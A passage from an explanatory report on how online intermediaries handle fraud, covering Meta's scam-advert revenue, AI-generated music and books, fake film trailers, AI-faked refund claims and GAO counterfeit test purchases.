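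Advertisers that spent more could also break the rules more often. A small advertiser had to be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being shut down. This may be less lenient than it looks, since an account that runs a million adverts will get more mistaken strikes than one that runs ten. But Meta also kept some large customers whose adverts mostly broke the rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its policy on deceptive practices. Meta kept the company as a customer and charged it more, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties.

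### How penalty bids work

The extra charge was a penalty bid, which from 2024 made suspected fraudsters below the 95 per cent threshold pay more to win an advertising auction. Reuters does not give the formula, but the earlier example of the pill seller can illustrate the effect.

Suppose an honest firm bids $25 per sale, and Meta charges a suspected fraudster 50 per cent more than the bid it has to beat. The suspect must then pay $37.50 to win. A fraudster who ships nothing can afford nearly $60, enough to win, but one who sends out a cheap substitute might be able to afford only $30.

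| Meta's policy | Suspect who can afford $60 | Suspect who can afford $30 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Suspect wins; Meta earns $25 | Suspect wins; Meta earns $25 |
| 50% penalty | Suspect wins; Meta earns $37.50 | Honest firm wins; Meta earns $20 |
| Ban | Honest firm wins; Meta earns $20 | Honest firm wins; Meta earns $20 |

The penalty removes the less profitable fraud and earns Meta an extra $12.50 from the more profitable one. The victim of the remaining fraud still loses $60, but Meta gets more of that money and the fraudster gets less. Reuters likewise described the financial effect on Meta as mixed, because higher prices would offset some of the revenue lost from selling fewer scam adverts.

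Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total advertising revenue. If so, the penalty must have driven some advertisers away. In the example, Meta gains $12.50 from each suspect who stays and loses $5 for each who leaves, so its revenue falls only if more than 71 per cent of them leave. If the next bidder offered $5 instead of $20, the threshold would be 38 per cent. Meta has not published the test results, so it is unclear how many advertisers left.

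Penalty bids also hurt honest firms that the software wrongly suspects. An honest seller who can afford $25 but would have to pay $30 to beat a $20 bid would lose the auction, while a fraudster with $60 to spend could still win. The surcharge is less effective against sellers who never ship anything, because they have the largest profit margins.

### Fines and the limit on lost revenue

One document anticipated fines of up to $1 billion over scam adverts. Another, from November 2024, said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that "present higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. It concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." At that rate, less than eight weeks of revenue from these adverts would cover a $1 billion fine.

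The comparison overstates what Meta would lose by removing these adverts, because other advertisers would buy much of the space. If the loss were a fifth of the income, as in the earlier auction, it would be $1.4 billion a year instead of $7 billion. A single fine of $1 billion would still be less than one year's loss.

According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, and not to vet advertisers more thoroughly by choice. Stone denied that this was company policy. In October 2024, however, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a "moderate" plan that concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. After the meeting they set targets for reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods:

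- 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025
- 6 per cent by the end of 2026
- 5.8 per cent in 2027

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of the company's revenue. The limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion, and it included revenue lost from honest adverts blocked by mistake as well as from scams. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

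The reduction targets partly support Stone's account. Cutting the share from 10.1 to 7.3 per cent would have removed about $4.6 billion of adverts a year at 2024 revenue, far more than the limit seems to allow. Replacement adverts would have recovered part of that money, and other teams may have had their own budgets. But even if the limit was flexible, the manager was telling staff to consider lost revenue when deciding which suspects to block.

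### The cost of checking every advertiser

Meta's most expensive option was universal advertiser verification. Staff estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to implement, according to the last of the main Reuters stories, republished in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified could cost up to another 4.8 per cent of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. Meta believed it could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks.

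Meta also had evidence that verifying advertisers would help. A 2022 analysis found that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Stone replied that Meta routinely disables such accounts, sometimes on the day they open, and that verification is "not a silver bullet."

In November 2024, staff saw an advantage in promising to verify all advertisers, because Meta could then set its own timetable and definition of verification. They planned to announce this in 2025, but Meta postponed and then cancelled the announcement. A document said only that the leadership had changed its mind. Meta instead adopted a "reactive only" position, under which it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it, as in Taiwan and Singapore. It also lobbied against such laws and cleaned up the results of advert-library searches that regulators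 were likely to make. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

In another internal analysis, Meta estimated that it could lose as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses. That is more than nine times the expected fines and close to the highest estimate for the first year of universal verification, about $9.9 billion. Verification would not remove all of this liability, because verified advertisers can lie too. But making Meta pay victims would probably give it a much stronger reason to check advertisers than the fines it expected.

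The European refund rules due for a vote this month are much narrower than that, so Meta's exposure under them should be well below $9.3 billion.

### Meta's crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. It sold most of the adverts through 11 large agencies, which shared their accounts with smaller agencies, so Meta often did not know who the advertiser was. These accounts also had special protection, so when Meta's software flagged one of their adverts, the advert stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen.

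In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of its revenue from China, more than $3 billion a year, came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April of that year, staff warned managers that the company needed to invest heavily in reducing the harm. Meta set up a team to focus on China, and by the end of the year the share from banned adverts had fallen to 9 per cent.

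Late in 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck," according to a document. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also ended a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies, which it had introduced in 2023. The newly approved agencies were soon bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from adverts that broke Meta's rules. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze before the end of 2024 because of this misconduct.

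Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg's instruction to staff on scams and other serious harms was "to redouble efforts to reduce them all across the globe, including in China." Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

In February 2025, managers abandoned the goal of making Chinese adverts as clean as those from other countries and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm from rising. Stone said Meta wanted to concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide. By the middle of the year, the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from banned adverts had risen to about 16 per cent.

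A staff review in May found 800 accounts that had sold $28 million of banned adverts in a month, mostly through protected agency accounts. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing the accounts behind $2.8 million of the harmful adverts, but first checked whether the advertising growth staff would object. According to the document, advertisers would move to other accounts and the revenue would return. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

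This is stronger evidence than a strategy memo, because banned adverts fell when Meta tightened enforcement and rose again when it relaxed. But the percentages also depend on how much honest Chinese companies spend. In mid-2024 Shein and Temu, two large retailers that Meta did not consider a source of the problem, were together spending about $17 million a day, a rate equal to a third of Meta's annual revenue from China. If both had stopped advertising, the banned share would have risen from 9 to less than 14 per cent without any increase in fraud, which would still not account for the rise to 16 per cent.

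Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity work, suggested that Meta measure how often each agency's adverts broke the rules and drop the agencies that were consistently worst (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). This would give agencies a reason to check their own clients. In early 2025 Meta tried a milder version, cutting commissions for agencies that brought in too many bad adverts, but Reuters found little sign that many of them had changed their behaviour.

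Fraudulent advertisers may also get past identity checks, even though a real identity is hard to fake. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that such advertisers used AI to forge documents in case Meta tried to verify their identities. A platform that accepts uploaded documents without checking them against official records may therefore verify people who don't exist.

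### How much the documents prove

The documents are good evidence of what Meta's staff believed and which options managers considered. In the replies Reuters quotes, Stone objected to how Reuters had selected and interpreted the documents but did not call them forgeries. Meta has also confirmed to investors that its work against illicit adverts can "adversely affect our revenue" and may do so materially in future.

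The documents are weaker evidence of how much fraud there was. Stone said Meta had made the 10.1 per cent estimate to justify planned spending on safety, and a team seeking a larger budget has some reason to make the problem look big. Nobody outside Meta has an official count to compare with the estimate. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026) records that a British minister, asked about platforms' revenue from fraudulent adverts, replied in April 2026 that the technology department had no data even on the number of such adverts.

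It is also hard to tell from a leak why a company did something. A memo that recommends waiting for regulators might be only one manager's opinion. Meta later cancelled its verification plan and disbanded the China team, which suggests the memo reflected company policy, but there could have been other reasons for both decisions. Reuters saw only some of Meta's records, and the rest might include cases in which executives accepted large losses to stop fraud.

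The documents also do not establish that Meta is worse than its competitors. A Meta review of fraudsters' online discussions in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on its platforms than on Google. Meta's consultant, Propellerfish, reported that TikTok was "stricter" in China and that Google required thorough identity checks. These findings all come from Meta or its consultant, and they do not show how Google or TikTok weighed lost revenue internally. The Tiffany trial produced a smaller record of this kind for eBay, including a manager's revenue estimate that covered both genuine and fake jewellery. eBay could explain its evidence in court, whereas Meta has not yet had to explain most of the leaked material there.

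### Lawsuits and policy changes since the leak

Several governments have used the documents to sue Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed on 11 May 2026 on behalf of all the state's residents, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that the county's complaint alleges Meta set limits to block anti-scam measures that cost too much. Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case in October. These complaints rely heavily on the Reuters reporting, so they do little to confirm it, although the courts could order Meta to hand over more records.

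Rhode Island is seeking civil penalties, refunds for consumers and Meta's profits from the scams. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the suit "unfounded." They also describe two recent cases on other subjects in which Meta faced far more than $1 billion. A New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over misleading statements about privacy, and it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle states' claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children. If courts treated scam adverts as severely, the comparison in the November 2024 document would have a very different result.

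Meta has meanwhile expanded advertiser verification. Verified advertisers supplied 55 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2025, and it aims for 90 per cent by the end of 2026. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) says the checks will cover the riskiest categories and leave out low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But the 10 per cent left unverified would be about $16 billion at 2024 revenue, as much as the leaked estimate for all scams and banned goods. The exemption is safe only if Meta can distinguish real small businesses from fraudsters posing as them.

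Progress also looks slower when measured by the number of advertisers. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that half of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Verified advertisers could still account for a much higher share of revenue, because a few large companies spend far more than thousands of small ones.

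Another change protects Meta more than its users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that, since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI makes to their adverts. This gives honest businesses more reason to check what the software writes, but not fraudsters who use false names. A contract between Meta and an advertiser does not by itself prevent a victim from suing Meta.

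The largest potential penalty for scam adverts is in Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam adverts. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission criticises Meta for failing to assess tactics such as AI-made impersonations of public figures, and to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam adverts. It says the risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments, and suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

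If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. On 2024 revenue, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, more than Meta thought it earned in a year from its highest-risk scam adverts. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, seven months before Meta's staff compared scam revenue with the likely cost of a settlement. Their calculation therefore depended on regulators settling for much less than the law allowed.

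## AI-made books, songs, videos and refund claims: what field studies have found

Nobody outside Meta can check its internal estimates. Songs, books and videos are easier for outside researchers to study because they can run detection software on the products. The software estimates whether AI made a product, but it can't be used to determine whether the seller lied about that or whether anyone bought it.

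### Deezer's count of AI-made songs

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. Since January 2025 it has scanned music for the usually inaudible traces that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 50,000 a day that November, when they were 34 per cent of uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. In June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all new uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

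*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the latest total of AI tracks Deezer has detected, 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That total is hard to reconcile with Deezer's other numbers. The company reported 13.4 million for 2025, which leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. The 42 million may include older tracks that Deezer found when it scanned its existing catalogue.

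Deezer also has a commercial interest in AI music being seen as a serious problem, because it has been selling its detection software to other companies since January 2026.

### Why uploads differ from listening

An upload count gives every new track the same weight, even if nobody plays it. The share of listening is plays of AI tracks divided by all plays, and new tracks compete for those plays with everything already on the service. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) puts Deezer's catalogue at 120 million songs. If listeners played every song equally often, 42 million AI tracks would get about a third of all plays, but Deezer puts their actual share at 1 to 3 per cent.

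That share is low partly because Deezer stops recommending tracks that its software detects as AI-made and keeps them out of its editorial playlists. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company did this to find out how many people would listen to such music without being steered to it. The share could be higher on a service that recommends AI tracks like any others.

Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of plays across the whole catalogue. Hiding AI tracks raises this figure too, because it removes genuine listeners but not bots. For example, if AI tracks had 85 fraudulent plays and 15 genuine ones, and recommending them tripled the genuine plays to 45, the fraudulent share would fall to about 65 per cent.

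Even so, AI tracks probably account for a minority of the fraud on Deezer. If they get 3 per cent of plays and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, they account for about 2.6 per cent of all plays, or a third of the 8 per cent of plays that are fraudulent. In November 2025, Deezer put AI tracks' share of plays at 0.5 per cent, which would make them about a twentieth of the fraud. The rest involved music that wasn't fully AI-generated, so removing every AI track would still leave a serious problem with artificial streaming.

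A third way to measure AI music is to count the listeners who come across it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that almost 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. These were different groups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many listeners have AI-generated tracks in their playlists without knowing it.

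The 57 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it could arise even if only one track in 600 were AI-made, assuming each person brought 500 tracks and AI songs were scattered among them at random.

### What Deezer and Spotify did

Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. It has labelled AI albums since June 2025, and by the end of 2026 it plans to let users exclude AI music from search results. CMU, a music trade publication, notes that streaming services had previously deleted AI tracks mainly when they had evidence of manipulated plays. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. Deezer loses almost nothing by deleting them, since unplayed tracks bring in no listeners. Other services have gone further. Paste Magazine reports that Bandcamp bans AI tracks and Tidal pays no royalties on them.

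Spotify publishes much less. In September 2025 it announced that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, nearly as many as were in its whole catalogue at the time. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* describes the tactics a new filter would look for, including mass uploads, duplicates under altered names and tracks that last just over the 30 seconds needed to earn a royalty. People used all of these tactics before generative AI, and Spotify did not give a separate figure for AI tracks. Like Deezer's upload count, the 75 million figure doesn't measure how often anyone played the tracks or how much they earned.

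At the same time, Spotify announced a stricter impersonation rule that requires a singer's permission for an AI copy of their voice (Business Today, 2025). The rule gives real artists clear grounds for complaint, but it doesn't cover songs credited to bands that never existed.

For those songs, Spotify relies on credits in which artists and their distributors can declare how they used AI. A 404 Media reporter later checked dozens of tracks and found no such disclosure on any of them. The reporter also cited SoullessMusic, an outside project that estimates AI artists' earnings from public play counts. It estimated that the small number of artists it tracked earn a total of $5.7 million a year, including $1.5 million for one of them, mikeeysmind. These estimates are rough, and the money isn't necessarily from fraud, since people may enjoy the songs and some may know that AI made them.

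### How Michael Smith collected millions in royalties

The best record of how AI-assisted streaming fraud works comes from a criminal case, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used software to play his own tracks on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from 2017 to 2024. The Department of Justice's indictment quotes his emails at length.

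Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts under invented names. He put many of the accounts on family plans, which cost less per person, and paid with debit cards issued to employees who didn't exist. Programs on rented cloud computers then played his music all day.

In October 2017 he worked out what this could earn:

- He had 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays.
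- At half a cent a play, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Each account would therefore earn about $95 a month. A place on a family plan costs a few dollars, so fraudsters can collect more in royalties than they spend on subscriptions, as CMU explains.

Smith needed more songs, because thousands of daily plays per song could look suspicious for a musician hardly anyone had heard of. Dividing his daily plays among 100,000 songs instead of 100 would reduce the number per song from more than 6,600 to fewer than seven. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, which agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 tracks a month in return for the greater of $2,000 or 15 per cent of the revenue. The supplier told him that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'." Smith generated names for the songs and artists, including a song called "Zygotic Washstands"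 and an artist called "Calm Knuckles". By June 2019 he reported earning about $110,000 a month, and he asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays more thinly.

The streaming services made some money from this too. According to the indictment, Smith put more than $1.3 million of his royalties onto the debit cards that paid for the accounts. If the services received all of it and passed on an illustrative 70 per cent to rights holders, they kept about $390,000, far less than other musicians lost.

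Several companies suspected him early on. A distributor, which places independent musicians' work on streaming services, warned him in March 2018 that one song showed signs of abuse. In October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to withdraw his music. He replied that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever." In March 2019 one of the streaming services told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud. That service had evidently removed some of his music, because he demanded that it restore it.

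Smith continued for about five more years. In one month of 2023 his accounts produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). A service that totaled plays by payee instead of by song would have had a better chance of catching him. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that pays US songwriters, noticed irregularities and withheld his payments, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The collective distributes other people's money and earns nothing from subscriptions, so it had no revenue to lose by stopping him.

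Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 and put his royalties at more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. He also agreed to return about $8 million, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), which calls his conviction the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on any one artist, which is probably true. Some services now charge distributors for artificial streaming, which gives distributors a reason to look for it.

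### AI-written books on Amazon

Amazon lets anyone publish through its Kindle Direct Publishing service. In September 2023 it limited each account to three new titles a day and said this would affect very few publishers. That is plausible, since the limit still allows more than a thousand books a year. It prevents a seller from uploading hundreds of books in a day from one account, but does little to stop sellers who spread their uploads over time or use several accounts.

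Amazon also began requiring publishers to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if a person had heavily edited them afterwards. Authors who write a book themselves and use AI to improve it don't have to declare this. Only Amazon sees the declarations, and in late 2025 British publishers were still urging it to label AI-written books. Amazon may know how many of its authors admit to using AI, but outsiders have to guess from the text. The rule also relies on sellers to answer honestly. A seller who has invented a herbalist has little reason to do so, although a false answer gives Amazon grounds to remove the book.

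Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, tested 558 books published in Amazon's herbal remedies category between January and September 2025 and judged that AI had probably written 82 per cent of them. The Guardian reported that one of these, *Natural Healing Handbook*, was a bestseller in the category. Its author was supposedly an Australian herbalist called Luna Filby, but the newspaper could find no trace of her apart from her Amazon page. Originality.ai later tested 844 recent books in the "Success" category of self-help and judged that AI had probably written 77 per cent of them.

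Like Deezer's upload count, these figures are shares of new titles, so they don't measure what proportion of the herbal books people buy are AI-written. They also don't measure deception, because a real herbalist might have used AI to write a book, and a fraudster with an invented biography might have hired a human ghostwriter. To estimate how many books are deceptive, someone would have to check whether each author exists and has the qualifications claimed, which takes much longer than running a detector.

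Amazon earns money from these books whoever wrote them. On a $15 paperback, it keeps 40 per cent of the price, or $6, and deducts the printing cost from the publisher's share.

### How false positives distort an estimate

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI-written books, and it wrongly flags some that people wrote, which are its false positives. Let *p* be the true share of AI-written books, *s* the proportion of them that the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of human-written books that it wrongly flags. The share it reports is

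*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written books and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. (These rates are illustrative.) In a sample of 1,000 books, it would produce these results:

| True share of AI-written books | AI-written books flagged | Human-written books flagged | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 13.5% |
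| 50% | 450 | 25 | 47.5% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 73% |

When AI-written books are rare, the share of books the detector flags is more than three times the true share, because it wrongly flags some of the many human-written books. When AI-written books are common, the flagged share is too low, because the AI-written books it misses outnumber the human-written books it wrongly flags. At these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a third of the books are AI-written.

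Rearranging the formula gives the corrected figure, *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), which would raise the 82 per cent reported for herbal remedies to about 91 per cent. False positives alone are unlikely to explain such a high reported figure. If half the books were AI-written and the detector caught all of them, it would still have to wrongly flag 64 per cent of the human-written books to report 82 per cent.

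But the correction works only if the detector's error rates hold for herbal books. Detector companies usually measure these rates on texts whose origin they know. Herbal books may be more formulaic than those texts, or their authors may have used AI to polish their English. Amazon doesn't require anyone to declare that kind of help, and detectors can mistake it for AI authorship.

False positives matter more when a host uses the detector to remove books. In the 80 per cent row, only 10 of the 730 flagged books are human-written, so a host that deleted every flagged title would do little harm to honest authors. In the 2 per cent row, 49 of the 67 flagged books are human-written, so nearly three-quarters of the deleted books would be by honest authors. The same software could therefore be good enough for herbal remedies but far too unreliable for literary fiction.

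Deezer reports much lower error rates for music. It says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. On a day with 90,000 new tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. If those rates are right, Deezer's upload figures should be close to the truth. A scan of 100 million human-made tracks could still wrongly flag up to 10,000, although Deezer tries to reduce the risk by labelling albums rather than single tracks.

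False alarms could also slightly inflate the figure for people's playlists. If each track were tested separately, someone with 500 human-made tracks would have up to a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Fake film trailers on YouTube

Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, specialised in trailers for films that studios had announced but not yet advertised, or had never planned to make. They mixed genuine clips with AI-generated images. The trade publication Deadline investigated them in March 2025 and found that Screen Culture had made 23 trailers for *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, some of which appeared above the official one in YouTube's search results. Together the channels had more than two million subscribers and a billion views.

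The studios owned the characters and much of the footage, so they could have asked YouTube to take the trailers down. Deadline reported that several, including Warner Bros. Discovery, Sony and Paramount, had instead asked YouTube for the advertising revenue from some of the trailers.

YouTube normally keeps 45 per cent of the advertising revenue on a video of this kind and gives the channel 55 per cent. If a fake trailer earns $1,000, the money could be divided as follows:

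| What the studio does | YouTube | Channel | Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $450 | $550 | none |
| Claims the revenue | $450 | none | $550 |
| Has the video removed | none | none | none |

A claim takes away the channel's reason to make that trailer, but the video stays up and still deceives viewers. YouTube earns the same as before, and the studio now earns more if the fake is popular. If YouTube removed the video, it would recover part of the $450 elsewhere, as with a banned advert. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the arrangement. Its members' faces appeared in the trailers too, but the studios owned the copyright.

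After Deadline's report, YouTube stopped both channels from earning advertising revenue. It let them earn again later in 2025, after they added labels such as "concept trailer" to their videos. This was a reasonable settlement, because a clearly labelled fan trailer is unlikely to deceive viewers. But the labels then disappeared from many of the videos, and in December 2025 YouTube closed both channels for breaking its rules on spam and misleading descriptions. Disney had sent Google a legal complaint about AI and Disney characters shortly before, but it is unclear whether this affected the decision.

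The case involves two prominent channels, so it can't show how common such videos are. In late 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing tried a broader count by opening a new YouTube account and recording what the site recommended. Kapwing classed 104 of the first 500 short videos as low-quality AI content. This is closer to a measure of what people see than an upload count is, but it covers one account with no viewing history, and most of those videos may not have been presented as anything other than AI-made.

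### AI-made evidence in refund claims

In refund fraud, the buyer deceives the seller by using AI to fake a picture of damage to a genuine product. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people about it. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo, including one person who had worked for both.

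Many Chinese platforms allow "refund-only" claims, in which buyers get their money back without returning the goods. The policy makes sense for cheap or perishable items, which cost more to send back than they are worth, but it means nobody inspects the product. Interviewees described pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and a plastic phone case snapped neatly in half. One merchant found that a buyer had used the same altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once.

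Platform software approved many claims automatically. According to one platform worker, the software often mistook AI images for photos of real defects. Others said that some refunds went through before the merchant received the returned goods, and that fraudsters then sent back a counterfeit or had the parcel redirected to themselves.

Merchants check refund photos for physically implausible damage, look at the hidden data for the camera and time, and share suspicious pictures with other shops. They also ask for a video or photos from several angles, because image generators have trouble keeping an object consistent from different sides. Most customers refuse, but honest customers may refuse too. These checks will become less useful as the generators improve.

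The larger problem is that disputing a refund often costs a merchant more than it can expect to recover, while the buyer can make another fake picture for almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a merchant disputes a 30-yuan refund (about $4), the dispute takes 8 yuan of staff time, and merchants win one such case in five. The merchant would recover 6 yuan on average, so it would lose money by fighting even when it is certain the picture is fake.

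Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that platforms usually sided with buyers and that only high-value appeals had much chance of success. Buyers could also threaten bad reviews, which lower a shop's position in search results. Merchants bore most of the losses. Platforms may absorb some of the smallest ones, since one platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan were generally approved as an "internal loss". Platforms applied stricter checks to expensive goods and to accounts with an unusual number of refunds.

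The study is good evidence of how the fraud works and why merchants give in, but it does not estimate how common the fraud is, so a platform could accept every account in it and still argue that such claims are rare. It also relies on people who had dealt with refund fraud and couldn't always tell whether a picture was fake, and it includes no interviews with buyers who had genuine complaints.

### Who loses, who complains and what the host does

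| | Who loses money | Who can complain | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Other musicians, in small amounts | Distributors, record companies and royalty bodies that see the play data | Deezer labels AI tracks, stops recommending them and withholds royalties on fake plays; Spotify removes spam |
| Books | Readers, and real authors who lose sales | Readers; authors if someone copies their text | Amazon limits uploads and requires a private declaration |
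| Film trailers | Studios, unless they claim the revenue | Studios, through copyright | YouTube redirected revenue, then stopped payments, then closed the channels |
| Refund claims | Mostly merchants | Merchants, with little success on cheap items | Platforms approve many claims automatically and check suspicious accounts |

Having someone able to complain is clearly not enough to make platforms police fraud. The studios had the strongest legal position of anyone in the table and used it to collect money from the fakes. Chinese merchants know which sale went wrong and can appeal, but the platform has more to gain from keeping buyers happy, and most merchants need to stay where their customers shop. This is close to what the economic models predict.

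Publicity seems to have mattered for the trailers, since the studios already knew about them and YouTube stopped paying the channels only after Deadline published its report. YouTube's share of the revenue had been the same whether the channel or the studio received the rest, so embarrassment is a plausible cause, though one case can't establish it.

Deezer's policing is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because fake plays take money from musicians, not from the service. But Deezer is much smaller than Spotify, and a reputation for protecting artists may help it attract subscribers and sell its detector. Amazon doesn't sell a detector, and its readers may never discover that Luna Filby doesn't exist.

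## Test purchases, test adverts and removal requests

To test how hard an intermediary tries to stop fraud, outsiders have to use its service. They can buy suspicious goods, place an advert for an invented scam, or report a fraud and see whether the intermediary removes it. Detection software can estimate whether AI wrote a herbal handbook, but it can't measure how hard Amazon tries to keep deceptive books off its site.

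### The GAO's 47 purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, bought 47 items under false identities from outside sellers on Amazon, eBay, Walmart, Newegg and Sears Marketplace. The brand owners and the safety certifier UL examined the goods without knowing who had sold them and judged 20 to be counterfeit, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2018).

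| Product | Bought | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Nike Air Jordan shoes | 15 | 0 |
| Yeti travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| Urban Decay cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| UL-certified phone chargers | 10 | 1 |

This does not mean that 43 per cent of the goods on these sites were fake. GAO itself called the sample "nongeneralizable", because of how it chose the items:

- It picked four products that US customs officers often seize as counterfeits.
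- It generally took the cheapest offers, including shipping.
- It bought no more than one item from any seller on a site, so a seller with ten customers counted as much as one with ten thousand.

The first two choices probably raised the share of fakes, but GAO also avoided sellers with ratings below 60 per cent, which may have lowered it. The total also depends on the mix of products. If 80 of every 100 purchases had been shoes, 10 chargers, 5 mugs and 5 cosmetics, the same rate of fakes for each product would have given a total of about 9 per cent. Even the results for single products are uncertain. If one pair of shoes in ten were fake, an investigator who bought 15 pairs would find no fakes about a fifth of the time.

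Tiffany's purchases on eBay had similar limits, and the trial judge thought them a poor guide to the overall rate of counterfeits. But GAO's results show that a careful buyer on a well-known site could easily end up with a fake. GAO bought from sellers with average ratings above 90 per cent, and some of the fakes came from sellers rated as high as 100 per cent. Each of the five sites supplied at least one counterfeit.

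One fake mug had a label that misspelled "Made in China", but other items were hard to identify as fake without a genuine one for comparison, so their buyers would have had little reason to complain.

### Newer test purchases

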